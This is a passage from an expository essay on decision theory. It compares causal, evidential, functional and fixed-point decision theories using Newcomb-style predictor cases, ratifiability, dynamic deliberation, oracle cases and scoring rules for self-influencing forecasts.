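| **He goes to Aleppo** | 0 | 1 |
| **He goes to Damascus** | 1 | 0 |

If p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, and he is sure that the prediction is right, then Aleppo is worth 1 − p and Damascus is worth p. The more he expects to go to one city, the better the other looks. If he settles on either city, he has almost conclusive evidence that he should go to the other.

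In Newcomb's problem, the agent's expectation changes how much both options are worth but never which is better. In the version in *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007), an open box holds 1. A closed box holds 10 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. He is right 90 percent of the time.

| | 10 in the closed box | Nothing in the closed box |
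|---|---|---|
| **She takes only the closed box** | 10 | 0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | 11 | 1 |

If p is her credence that she will take only the closed box, her credence that it holds 10 is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Under CDT, taking only the closed box is then worth 1 + 8p and taking both is worth 2 + 8p, so she should take both whatever she expects to do. Under EDT, she should take only the closed box.

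The next table compares the three problems. In each column, p is the agent's credence that she will take the option named first.

| p | Box A, box B | Aleppo, Damascus | Closed box only, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 |
| 0.2 | 2, 3.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.6, 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 6 |
| 0.8 | 8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 7.4, 8.4 |
| 1 | 10, 0 | 0, 1 | 9, 10 |

Suppose the agent does whatever CDT recommends at her current p. In Newcomb's problem, her response function is flat at 0, like the one for the comet, so the only accurate forecast is that she will take both boxes. With boxes A and B, it jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 2/7, so both 0 and 1 are fixed points. In Death in Damascus, it drops from 1 to 0 at p = 1/2, so no definite forecast is accurate. The same is true of the contrarian who stays at home whenever people expect him to go out.

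### Ratifiable choices

In 1983, Richard Jeffrey proposed a test that uses these differences. Before acting, the agent imagines that she has finally decided on an option and asks whether it still looks best. If it does, the option is ratifiable. As Arntzenius notes, Jeffrey used the test to defend EDT in cases like Newcomb's. Once the agent has decided to take only the closed box, that decision gives her all the evidence her choice can provide about the box's contents. Taking both boxes would then bring her 1 more, so the decision to take only the closed box is not ratifiable, while a decision to take both is.

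Both of Ann's options, box A and box B, are ratifiable. If she is sure that she will take A, A is worth 10 and B is worth nothing. If she is sure that she will take B, B is worth 4 and A is worth nothing. Both options remain ratifiable if the predictor is right only 90 percent of the time, since A then beats B by 9 to 0.4 when she is sure of A, and B beats A by 3.6 to 1 when she is sure of B. The test therefore gives Ann no reason to prefer 10 to 4. In Death in Damascus neither city is ratifiable, so the man cannot use the test to choose between them.

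### Deliberating in small steps

Skyrms (1990) developed a theory of dynamic deliberation, in which an agent reaches a choice gradually. She compares her options, shifts her act credences a little towards those that look better, and works out what she can learn about the world from the shift. She then compares the options again, and continues until she has no reason to shift further.

Arntzenius states two conditions on the shifts, both of which use the average value of the agent's options, weighted by her current credence in each. She may raise her credence only in options worth more than this average, and her total credence in those options must go up. For instance, she could add to her credence in each above-average option the amount by which its value exceeds the average, then divide all her credences by their new total so that they sum to 1.

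Suppose Ann is choosing between boxes A and B and starts with credence p = 0.3 that she will choose A. At that credence, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2.8, so the weighted average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 2.8 = 2.86. A exceeds this average by 0.14, so her new credence in A is (0.3 + 0.14)/(1 + 0.14), or about 0.386. The table shows her credence in A after further revisions and, for comparison, the results of starting just below 2/7.

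| Revisions made | Starting at 0.25 | Starting at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.386 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.961 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.987 |

An agent who starts at exactly 2/7 stays there, but the slightest change of mind moves her away, as with the bank run at 0.6. The result does not depend on the size of her steps, because any rule that meets Arntzenius's conditions moves her towards B when she is below 2/7 and towards A when she is above it.

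Small steps matter in Death in Damascus, because if the man became certain of whichever city looked better, he would keep changing his mind forever. With the same gradual rule, if he starts 80 percent sure that he will go to Aleppo, his credence goes to 0.541, 0.518, 0.508 and 0.504. It settles at one half wherever he starts, although if he starts out certain that he will go to Damascus, it does so after a first jump. In Newcomb's problem, if a person starts evenly divided, her credence that she will take only one box falls to one third, one quarter and one fifth, and she eventually becomes as good as certain that she will take both.

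The stopping points are called deliberational equilibria. According to *Dynamic Deliberation*, an account of Skyrms's theory, an equilibrium can be a decision on one act or a fixed point of indecision, with the credence spread over several acts. In a state of indecision, the credences are the best estimate of what the agent would do if she had to choose at once. According to the same account, the theory dates back to 1982, when Skyrms compared CDT-based and EDT-based deliberation. He found that EDT-based deliberation had counterintuitive features, which weakened attempts by Jeffrey and Ellery Eells to show that EDT reliably agrees with CDT in the cases that had motivated CDT.

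Deliberation in small steps also connects single decisions with games. If Ann and Ben start with the same credences about what each of them will do, regard their choices as independent, and know each other's rules for revising credences, then the equilibria of their deliberation are exactly the Nash equilibria of their game, a result Arntzenius takes from Skyrms. Suppose they are choosing between the café and the park again, and both start with a credence of 0.4 that each will go to the café. They end up at the café, because 0.4 is above one third. If they had started at 0.3, they would have ended up at the park, which both like less. The theory does not explain why they should start from the same credences, or from any particular ones.

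### Choosing without regret

Arntzenius uses deliberational equilibria to deal with cases in which CDT seems to guarantee regret. In an example he takes from the philosopher Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he would like to press it if he is not one himself. Pressing is worth 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He initially thinks he has only a 1 percent chance of being one, so pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he also thinks that nine out of ten people who would press the button are psychopaths, and that nobody who would refuse is one. Pressing is therefore worth −89 once he is sure that he will press, and 10 once he is sure that he won't.

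In Arntzenius's view, anyone who can tell in advance that she will regret what she decides is not fully rational. He therefore has Johnny gradually become more confident that he will press the button, and so more confident that he is a psychopath, until pressing is worth exactly 0. This happens when he is about 9 percent confident that he is a psychopath and 10 percent confident that he will press. (Arntzenius gives slightly lower figures, but at those figures pressing would still be worth 1.) By Brouwer's theorem, such an equilibrium exists if the agent has finitely many options, could be in only finitely many situations, and revises her credences by a continuous rule.

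It is less clear whether Johnny should then press the button. Arntzenius calls his final state a mixed decision, meaning only that Johnny ends his deliberation with those credences. Johnny does not toss a weighted coin, since people seldom have a suitable device and having one would add options to the problem. On this view, decision theory evaluates credences about acts and no longer determines which acts are rational, which Arntzenius himself calls "odd, to say the least". Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, also objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility.

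Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in which being in equilibrium is fatal. Death predicts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man if he ends his deliberation unsure where he is going. His only equilibrium is to be evenly divided, and then she kills him. If he commits to either city, he survives with probability 0.4, although neither city is ratifiable. Arntzenius tries to rule out predictors who respond abruptly to an agent's final credences, arguing that physical processes are continuous. But even if the chance that the sister strikes rose smoothly with the man's uncertainty and reached 1 when he was evenly divided, being evenly divided would still be his only equilibrium, and she would still kill him.

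James Joyce, whose defence of act credences relied on Velleman, stays closer to ordinary CDT. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2011), he argues that Egan misapplied CDT by making agents commit before they had processed all their information about what their acts would cause. In slides for a talk, Joyce works through another of Egan's cases, in which an agent must decide whether to shoot the tyrant Alfred. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it, and refraining is worth 0. The agent's credence that she has the lesion starts at 0.3, so shooting has an expected value of 4. This credence would rise to 0.75 if she were sure that she would shoot, making the expected value −5, and fall to 0.125 if she were sure that she would refrain, making it 7.5.

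Joyce rejects Egan's claims that CDT requires her to shoot and that refraining is the only rational choice. As she leans towards shooting, her credence in the lesion rises. Once it reaches 0.5, she is 60 percent confident that she will shoot and the two acts are equally good, so she has no reason to lean further and CDT permits either. The calculation that gave shooting a value of 4 was correct for her original credences, but it left out evidence that she could get by deliberating. She may still regret her choice once she notices which act she has chosen, but she can no longer say that she chose without using what she knew.

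Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, defends CDT differently, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent chooses among intentions rather than acts. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers how dynamic deliberation fits with an appeal to risk aversion. This appeal is somewhat plausible because in both of Egan's cases the act people distrust is a gamble and the alternative is a sure thing.

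### Does the starting credence matter too much?

Suppose Ann and Ben each face their own pair of boxes, A and B, and have the same tastes and the same evidence about the predictor. Ann starts with a credence of 0.25 that she will take A, and Ben starts with 0.30. Both deliberate exactly as Joyce recommends, but Ann takes B and gets 4, while Ben takes A and gets 10. Joyce's advice to use all available information works well for Alfred's would-be assassin, who reaches the same balance from almost any starting point, but it can't help Ann because she has already followed it.

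Gallow accepts much of CDT but counts this as a fault in it. He thinks a rational prohibition should not disappear just because someone violates it. When p is 0.2, CDT forbids Ann to take A, but if she takes it and is sure that she is taking it, CDT recommends A. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, a permission to go to Aleppo disappears when the man uses it.

A causalist can reply that what people ought to do often depends on what they believe. In an example of Hare and Hedden's, a hungry party guest ought, in one sense, to eat some hors d'oeuvres because she doesn't know they carry botulism. If her beliefs about the food matter, it is not obvious why Ann's beliefs about herself shouldn't. Suppose Ann has chosen B in nine of ten similar problems. The predictor presumably knew this, so A is probably empty, and a low p reflects good evidence about the boxes. Some causalists even use the dependence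 of CDT's advice on the agent's expectations. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses it to answer a dilemma that Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga raised for CDT in a world with deterministic laws, where the laws serve as predictors.

The reply is weaker if, as Joyce also holds, a free agent may set aside evidence about what she is likely to do. Ann could then choose a starting credence of 0.25 or 0.30 without making a mistake, and her choice would still determine whether she gets 4 or 10. A causalist can avoid this by requiring Ann's starting credence to follow her evidence, but then gives up some of the freedom that made act credences seem compatible with deliberation.

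Gallow also thinks that CDT gets something right here. A friend who looked inside the boxes and saw 4 in B and nothing in A would want Ann to take B, and if she did, she would be choosing the better box. The man in Damascus, by contrast, always goes to the city that a well-informed friend would want him to avoid. This explains why B is a sensible choice for someone who already expects to take it, but not why Ann should expect to take it in the first place.

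Arntzenius accepts that a deliberator's starting point can decide where she ends up, and calls this "a bit unfortunate for an ideally rational person". He therefore gives up the deliberation process but keeps its equilibria. He suggests that an ideally rational person is always in an equilibrium worth at least as much as any other. For boxes A and B, being sure of choosing A is worth 10, being sure of choosing B is worth 4, and staying at a 2/7 probability of choosing A is worth about 2.9, so she should be sure of A. Kőszegi and Rabin's shopper chooses among her consistent plans in the same way.

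Comparing 10 with 4, however, brings back the kind of reasoning that causalists reject. Gallow gives an example in which a predictor has put 100 in each of two boxes if he foresaw that Ann would take the left one, and 10 in each if he foresaw that she would take the right one. The boxes have the same contents, so under CDT it makes no difference which she takes, and every credence is an equilibrium. But the equilibrium in which she is sure of taking the left box is worth the most, so Arntzenius's rule favours it, even though taking the left box gets her no more than taking the right. The rule is less extreme than EDT, under which Ann should pay up to 90 to take the left box. If that box costs even 1, taking it is worse than taking the right box at every credence, so being sure of taking it is no longer an equilibrium that the rule could favour.

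One can rank ratifiable acts without this effect. The philosopher David Barnett proposed in 2022 that ratifiability comes in degrees. One way to measure the degree is by how far an act beats its rival when the agent is sure she will perform it. A beats B by 10 when Ann is sure of A, and B beats A by 4 when she is sure of B, so she should take A. For Gallow's two identical boxes, both margins are zero, so neither box is better.

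Suppose that the predictor also pays Ann a bonus of 10 if he foresaw B, whichever box she takes. Being sure of B is then worth 14 and being sure of A is still worth 10, so Arntzenius's rule switches to B. The margins are still 10 and 4, so the margin rule still recommends A. This seems the better answer for a causalist, because Ann's choice has no effect on the bonus. But the margin rule has a drawback too. If Ann starts at p = 0.1, she thinks that A is probably empty and values it at 1, against 3.6 for B, yet the rule still recommends A. A defender of the rule has to say that Ann may disregard her opinion about the boxes because it rests only on what she expects to do.

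A measure of this kind also guides choice when no act is ratifiable. Suppose the journey to Aleppo lowers the man's utility by 0.1 and the journey to Damascus doesn't lower it. Then Aleppo is worse than Damascus by 1.1 when he is sure of Aleppo, and Damascus is worse than Aleppo by 0.9 when he is sure of Damascus, so Damascus is the less regrettable choice. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, also revises CDT, aiming to accept Egan's verdicts while staying as close to CDT as possible. Causalists have not settled on one of these revisions, and some, like Joyce, think none is needed.

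### Choosing when an oracle has seen the outcome

Predictors work from evidence about the agent, but we can also imagine someone who has seen the future, as in Rennick's example of Billy and the game show. Gallow uses "foreknowledge" only for beliefs about the future that future events have caused. He knows that it will snow in Toronto next winter, but this isn't foreknowledge, because he bases that belief on past winters. An agent with foreknowledge gets it from an oracle, such as a time traveller or a crystal ball. David Lewis thought such cases were much more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow argues that the hard ones only repeat the problems CDT already has with predictors.

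Some of these cases need only a careful account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose that Ann can pay 50 for a bet that pays 150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells her that it will land tails. If she uses the coin's even chance, the bet looks worth 25, so she would wrongly take it. Gallow solves this by holding fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on her choice. Betting doesn't affect how the coin lands, so it would still land tails if she bet, and she would lose 50.

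In another case, what the oracle reveals does depend on her choice. Ann must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white one, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins 90 on heads and loses 90 on tails, but no money is at stake if she flips the white one. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails. If she flips the white coin, the prophecy was about that coin and gave her no information about the black one, which would have been worth 30 on average. If she flips the black coin, she loses 90. When her credence that she will flip the black coin is c, flipping it is worth 30(1 − c) − 90c = 30 − 120c, so it is better than flipping the white coin when c is below one quarter and worse when c is above it. As in Death in Damascus, neither choice is ratifiable.

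A pauper's decision about armour has the same structure as boxes A and B. The prince is sending him into battle tomorrow, where he has a 90 percent chance of surviving with armour and a 10 percent chance without it. Armour would cost him his savings. Gallow values the pauper's life at 10 and his savings at 1. The oracle tells the pauper he will survive.

| | Value of buying the armour | Value of not buying it |
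|---|---|---|
| **Sure that he will buy it** | 10 | 2 |
| **Sure that he won't buy it** | 9 | 11 |

If he is going to buy the armour, he will survive, very probably because of it. Going without would then have given him a one in ten chance of survival, for an expected value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he isn't going to buy it, he will survive anyway, and buying it would waste his savings and expose him to a 10 percent chance of death. Both choices are ratifiable, and CDT favours buying if he is more than 20 percent confident that he will buy. The two ways of ranking ratifiable acts disagree here. Arntzenius's rule favours going without, which is worth 11 against 10 for buying, while the margin rule favours the armour, which beats its alternative by 8 rather than 2. Anyone who thinks it reckless to go into battle unprotected because of a prophecy has some reason to prefer the margin rule.

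In all these cases, Gallow warns against fatalism, the thought that the outcome will be the same whatever one does. The pauper knows that he will survive, but if he is in fact going to buy armour, he doesn't know that he would survive without it. The philosopher Reuben Stern disagrees about a related case, in which an oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well smoke, because she already knows that her lungs will blacken. Gallow replies that if nothing else is likely to blacken them, smoking will be the cause, and it may well kill her. If she finds herself refusing the cigarette, she should begin to doubt the prophecy.

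Under Stern's theory, Ann holds the prophecy fixed while she evaluates each option. Gallow objects that this gives odd results in much simpler choices. Suppose Ann can take either 1 or 100, and the oracle says she will be 100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds this fixed while imagining that she takes the 1, taking the 1 looks as good as taking the 100.

Suppose instead that the oracle says she will take the 1. Under CDT, the 100 is better at every credence, as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem, so the prophecy gives her no reason to take less. Gallow compares her to someone who knows he will sleep through an important meeting and tells himself that he therefore has no reason to get up. He would lose that knowledge if he got up. Ann can likewise reach for the 100, and as she does, she should become increasingly confident that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembered what it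 said.

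## Decision theories that choose among self-consistent forecasts

Ann takes whichever box she expects to take, and gets 10 from box A or 4 from box B. Under causal decision theory, she can end up with 4 because she started out fairly confident that she would take B. Evidential decision theory and the newer functional decision theory both recommend A whatever she expected. Fixed-point decision theory treats her decision as a choice between the two forecasts.

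### Valuing an act for what it indicates

Under EDT, box A is worth what Ann would expect to get given that she takes it. If the predictor is always right, that is 10, against 4 for B. If he is right 90 percent of the time, it is 9 against 3.6. Neither calculation uses her credence that she will take A. Under CDT, Ann and Ben took different boxes when they started with credences of 0.25 and 0.30, but under EDT they both take A.

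Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, reaches the same answer by different reasoning. The agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. If the predictor made his forecast by working out what Ann's procedure would output, the forecast depends on that output too. She gets 10 from box A if her procedure outputs A and 4 from box B if it outputs B, so she takes A.

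The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that agents following logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, are really choosing which self-fulfilling belief about themselves to adopt. In its example, a person who thinks she is competent believes she can improve, works at it and becomes more competent, while a person who thinks she is incompetent doesn't try. Both beliefs come true, and the post recommends choosing the more productive one.

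A causalist objects that the predictor filled the boxes yesterday. If Ann is 20 percent confident that she will take A, she is also 80 percent confident that A is empty, and taking it will not put anything in it. EDT values A at 10 because taking it would be good news about its contents.

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, illustrate the objection with someone who wakes on a roof holding a rifle and can't remember who he is. Three government snipers are about to shoot at a despot, whom he also wants dead. He may be a lone assassin, or a dupe the government put there to take the blame. If he has the nerve to shoot, he is probably the assassin, and the despot's guards have probably discovered his plan and added protection. Each sniper has a 90 percent chance of hitting the despot if there is no extra protection and a 20 percent chance if there is.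 His own chances are 75 percent and 1 percent. Suppose also that his credence in extra protection is 0.8 if he shoots and 0.2 if he doesn't, and that the shots are independent. The table gives the probability that the despot dies.

| | No extra protection | Extra protection | Given his choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He shoots** | 0.9998 | 0.493 | 0.594 |
| **He doesn't shoot** | 0.9990 | 0.488 | 0.897 |

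Shooting makes the despot's death slightly more likely whether or not there is extra protection. EDT still recommends holding fire, because holding fire is evidence that the guards know nothing. FDT would probably recommend shooting, since the guards responded to a plan the shooter has forgotten, not to a prediction of what he would decide on the roof.

The objection still applies to FDT in Gallow's case of two boxes with identical contents. Like EDT, FDT recommends paying up to 90 for the left box, because the predictor put more in both boxes if he foresaw that choice. A defender can say that people who decide this way leave with more money. Causalists answer that the predictor rewarded them for being predictable in a certain way, and that once the boxes were filled, paying for the left one wasted money.

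For boxes A and B, the dispute is mostly about why to choose A, because A is ratifiable and a causalist who expects to take it will be content to do so. The reason matters if the predictor also pays Ann a bonus of 10 whenever it has predicted B. EDT, FDT and Arntzenius's rule then switch to B, although nothing she does now affects the bonus.

### When the agent is already certain

EDT doesn't need act credences, but it can fail to compare options if the agent has extreme ones. Suppose Ann is certain that she will take B. Her credence that A is full given that she takes it is normally defined as her credence that she takes A and it is full, divided by her credence that she takes A. Both credences are 0, so the ratio is undefined and EDT can't compare the boxes.

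Konek and Levinstein point to theories by Alfréd Rényi and Karl Popper that allow credences conditional on propositions with credence 0. Under these theories, Ann has credences conditional on taking A, but her other credences don't constrain them. She could believe that A would be empty if she took it. She would then take B, get the 4 she expected and never learn that she was wrong about A. A forecast that she will take B can therefore be self-fulfilling under EDT too.

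Ann might avoid this by never becoming quite certain. But if she is 99 percent confident of taking B, much of the remaining 1 percent may consist of accidents, such as reaching for B and knocking A into her lap. Suppose the predictor foresees her deliberate choices but not her accidents. If accidents make up a share s of the cases in which she ends up with A, then A is worth 10(1 − s) under EDT. Once s is above 0.6, that is less than 4, so she takes B as she expected. EDT gives her the right answer only if she has a sensible view of what deliberately taking A would indicate, and a small credence in A doesn't guarantee that.

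FDT has a similar difficulty, since an agent who knows that her procedure leads to B must ask what would follow if it led to A. In the comments on *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a reader said that he can know exactly what a chess program will do and still ask what would happen if it moved differently. The poster replied that for someone who knew all the facts of logic, supposing this would contradict them, and anything follows from a contradiction. Such an agent could reason only while it was still uncertain. People do reason as the reader described, but FDT needs a rule for doing so, and the poster admits to having "no idea" what that rule will look like.

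### Choosing the forecast itself

Abram Demski's *FixDT* (2023) starts from stories in which magic works only for people who believe in it. Someone who wants the magic to work should apparently believe that it will. An ordinary decision theory can't recommend this, because it takes the agent's probabilities as given, including the probability that the magic will work.

Demski therefore starts one step earlier. In his theory a belief is a function b from probability distributions to probability distributions. If the agent settled on the distribution p, then b(p) is what it thinks the probabilities would be. This is the response function again, except that it covers everything the agent has opinions about and describes the agent's own view, which may be mistaken. An opinion about something that the agent's credences don't affect, such as the comet's return, corresponds to a constant function.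 The agent must then satisfy two constraints:

1. The distribution it settles on must be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
2. Among the fixed points, it must take the one with the highest expected utility, calculated using p itself.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. A sentence X that means "the agent's credence in X is below one half" has the same response function as the contrarian, so no credence in X is accurate. Demski requires the agent to use a continuous approximation of this function, on the grounds that an agent knows its own credences only to limited precision. If the approximation falls in a straight line from 1 at a credence of 0.49 to 0 at 0.51, it has a fixed point at 0.5.

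In the case of Ann's two boxes, suppose she believes only that the prediction is right. Applied to any distribution, this belief rules out the cases in which her choice and the forecast differ, but it does not determine which box she will take. Every credence p that she will take A is therefore part of a fixed point, with expected utility 10p + 4(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1, so she becomes certain that she will take A and takes it.

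She can also combine beliefs by taking a weighted average of their outputs. Suppose she adds the belief, based on her habit, that she takes A with probability 0.2. As long as she gives some probability both to a correct forecast of A and to a correct forecast of B, the only fixed point has a credence of 0.2 in each of "I will take A" and "he foresaw A", whatever the weights. This fixed point has an expected utility of 5.2. An agent of this kind can choose its forecast only when its beliefs allow more than one fixed point.

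An agent that settled on probabilities and then decided how to act would make two decisions. Demski removes the second by letting the agent's probabilities control its actions directly. An action is then any part of the world that responds to those probabilities, such as a typist's fingers moving as she expects or a general's troops going where he expects. This is close to Velleman's view of intention, with expected utility in place of the desire to understand oneself.

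Suppose a robot's motor runs with probability 3p² − 2p³ when the robot has credence p that it will run. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If running the motor is worth 5 to the robot and leaving it off is worth 1, the fixed points have expected utilities of 1, 3 and 5. The robot compares all three and settles on a credence of 1, which has the highest expected utility, so the motor runs. Skyrms's deliberator instead repeatedly corrects an initial forecast, so its starting point can keep it from reaching the best fixed point.

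### Learning what responds to a forecast

The robot can do this only if it knows how its motor responds. Building this knowledge in would bring back the fixed list of actions that the theory was meant to remove. Demski would like the robot to learn it from experience but gives reasons to doubt that it can, though he doesn't claim to have proved this impossible.

A forecaster whose forecasts don't influence the event should lower them if she says 90 percent and the event happens 80 percent of the time. But if her forecasts do influence the event, saying 80 percent might lower the frequency to 70 percent or raise it to 100. She would need to try different forecasts and see how often the event follows each one. The robot sees only whether the motor runs after it has settled on a fixed point. It can reward a hypothesis for pulling the robot's credence towards what then happens, but if every hypothesis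 agreed with the credence it chose, the robot learns nothing.

As a numerical example of Demski's argument, suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. The true one is that the motor runs with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the false one is that it runs with probability p/2. The robot's belief is the average of the two, which is below p for every p above 0. The only fixed point is 0, so the robot settles there and the motor stays off. Under both hypotheses, the motor had no chance of running at that credence, so neither gains weight and the robot never finds out that it could have run the motor.

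The false hypothesis has this effect whenever its weight is more than 0.2. If its weight is 0.1, the best fixed point is about 0.94. At that credence, the true hypothesis gives the motor a 99 percent chance of running, while the false one gives it 47 percent. The motor nearly always runs, so the true hypothesis gains weight and the robot's credence moves towards 1. FixDT's success here therefore depends on the initial weights of the robot's hypotheses, even though the theory was supposed to stop an agent's success from depending on its initial probabilities.

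Any agent may fail to learn about acts it never tries, but an ordinary robot could switch its motor on once as an experiment. Under FixDT, the robot would need a credence that its own belief contradicts to do this, and the first constraint forbids that. Demski compares the problem to a weakness of futarchy, a proposal for letting betting markets make an organisation's decisions. If the organisation cancels bets about options it doesn't choose, someone who dislikes an option can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. The organisation then rejects the option and the bettor gets his money back, so his prediction is never tested. Demski thinks a market design by Caspar Oesterheld may be the best remedy, but he has no proposal for combining it with FixDT.

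The example with a weight of 0.1 worked because the fixed point at 1 is stable. Whether a fixed point is stable depends on the robot's wiring. When the robot's credence is near a stable fixed point, the true frequency is even nearer, so hypotheses that pull the credence towards that point do well. Near an unstable fixed point, such hypotheses do badly because the true frequency is farther from the point than the credence is. For example, if the robot wants its motor to run half the time and its credence settles on 0.52, the motor runs about 53 percent of the time, which counts against the hypotheses that were pulling the credence back to 0.5. Demski therefore suggests that an agent can learn stable fixed points but not unstable ones.

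| Probability that the motor runs | Slope at 0 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 1 | Stable fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3p² − 2p³ | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 2p − 3p² + 2p³ | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | None, though every credence is a fixed point |

With the second wiring, the robot could learn to run its motor half the time but not to turn it reliably on or off.

Stable fixed points are not necessarily good. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. It publishes only accurate forecasts, and when several would be accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. Its analysts find that the number of runs follows the forecast but is about 5 percent higher on average. If the network forecasts 20 runs, there are 21, and if it then forecasts 21, there are about 22. At this rate, the number of runs doubles after about 14 corrections. A forecast of no runs would be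 accurate, but after even the slightest departure from zero, each correction moves the forecast further away.

The executives ask reporters to publish 10 percent less than they expect. If the reporters expect last week's total again, the next total is 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945, times last week's, and the runs slowly die out. Demski took the idea from active inference, in which the brain skews its predictions towards success. He objects that the published figures are no longer anyone's probabilities, so the network has given up the accuracy that made them worth publishing. He adds that viewers who notice the bias can correct for it, after which the runs grow as before.

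A designer could instead put the bias in the motor, for example by making it run with probability p + 0.2(1 − p). The only fixed point is then 1, and it is stable. But to bias the motor toward the better act, the designer must already know that running is better, or the motor must compute it. The more reliably the motor picks the better act, the less the robot's choice of forecast contributes. A motor that always performed the act with the highest expected utility would return the robot to ordinary decision theory.

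### Does choosing a belief cost accuracy?

Hilary Greaves published a purely epistemic version of the problem in 2013. In her case Leap, which Konek and Levinstein discuss at length, Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is therefore a fixed point, as with the motor that copies the robot's credence.

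Under FixDT, Bob should be certain of success, because he wants to get across. Greaves asks what he should believe if he cares only about accuracy. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which is 1 if he succeeds and 0 if he fails. If his credence in success is x, his expected inaccuracy is x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x). This is 0.25 at a credence of one half and 0 at a credence of 0 or 1, so Bob seems to do best by being certain of either success or failure. Yet his chance of success matches whatever credence he adopts, and it is hard to see what is wrong with a credence of one half when the chance is also one half.

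Konek and Levinstein resolve this by evaluating credences in two ways. Adopting a credence is an act, and it is good if it causes good results. By that standard Bob should adopt 0 or 1, which would make him most accurate. A credence is also a state, and it is good if it fits the world as it is. If Bob's credence is one half, he knows that his chance is one half, and given that chance no other credence would have lower expected inaccuracy. Konek and Levinstein hold that only the evaluation of states belongs to epistemic rationality, so they permit every credence in Leap. In support, they compare finding out what present a partner wants with buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks. The pill may produce the better match, but using it doesn't make someone good at choosing presents.

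Two more of Greaves's cases show further differences between the evaluations. In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she seems to lack confidence, and her chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. In Imps, Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten others are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is Emily's credence that the first child is there.

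| Case | Credences that Konek and Levinstein permit | Credences that cause the least expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | Any | 0 or 1 |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imps | 1 | 0 |

If Emily denies that the child in front of her is there, she is completely wrong about that child and completely right about the other ten, so her total inaccuracy is 1. If she believes the child is there, she must be uncertain about the other ten, and her expected total inaccuracy is 2.5. Greaves thought that a theory based only on accuracy would therefore require Emily to deny what she sees. Konek and Levinstein's account avoids this result because, whatever Emily believes, she knows that a credence of 1 that the child is there matches the facts.

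The credences they permit are the fixed points in all three cases, so FixDT's first constraint permits the same credences as their account. The constraint can lead to a worse outcome. Alice would be guaranteed a promotion if she were certain that she wouldn't get it, but that belief would be false, so under FixDT she settles on a credence of 0.5 and has an even chance. FixDT never requires her to hold a credence that she expects to be wrong given its own effects.

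FixDT may still lead an agent to accept more uncertainty than necessary. If the most useful of the bank-run forecasts were 0.6, its expected squared error would be 0.24, compared with 0.09 for either 0.1 or 0.9. Konek and Levinstein would call the choice among accurate credences a practical matter, since their account is about when agents are in a bad state, not what they should do. Antill would object more strongly, because he denies that anyone may adopt a self-fulfilling belief for practical reasons. The best defence of FixDT against him is that the robot decides for practical reasons what its motor will do, and its credence about the motor is accurate because it has decided.

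### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A newspaper can pay for honest forecasts using a scoring rule, which sets the forecaster's reward based on her forecast and the outcome. A rule is strictly proper if her expected score is highest only when she reports her true credence, assuming that the report doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what such rules reward when the report does affect the event. The forecaster then chooses the report with the highest expected score, taking into account its effect on the outcome, so she is in effect evaluating her report as an act.

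She generally shouldn't report a fixed point. Suppose an event has probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p, so the only fixed point is 0.4, and the newspaper penalises her by the squared error. If she reports 0.4, her expected penalty is 0.24. If she reports 0, the event has probability 0.2 and her expected penalty is 0.2. She does better by publishing a forecast she knows is wrong, because it makes the event easier to predict.

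Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, even when there is only one fixed point and repeated correction would lead to it. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, the best report for a randomly drawn smooth response function is almost never a fixed point strictly between the extremes. For the squared-error rule and a yes-or-no event, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most half the steepest slope of f. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses, the best report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities.

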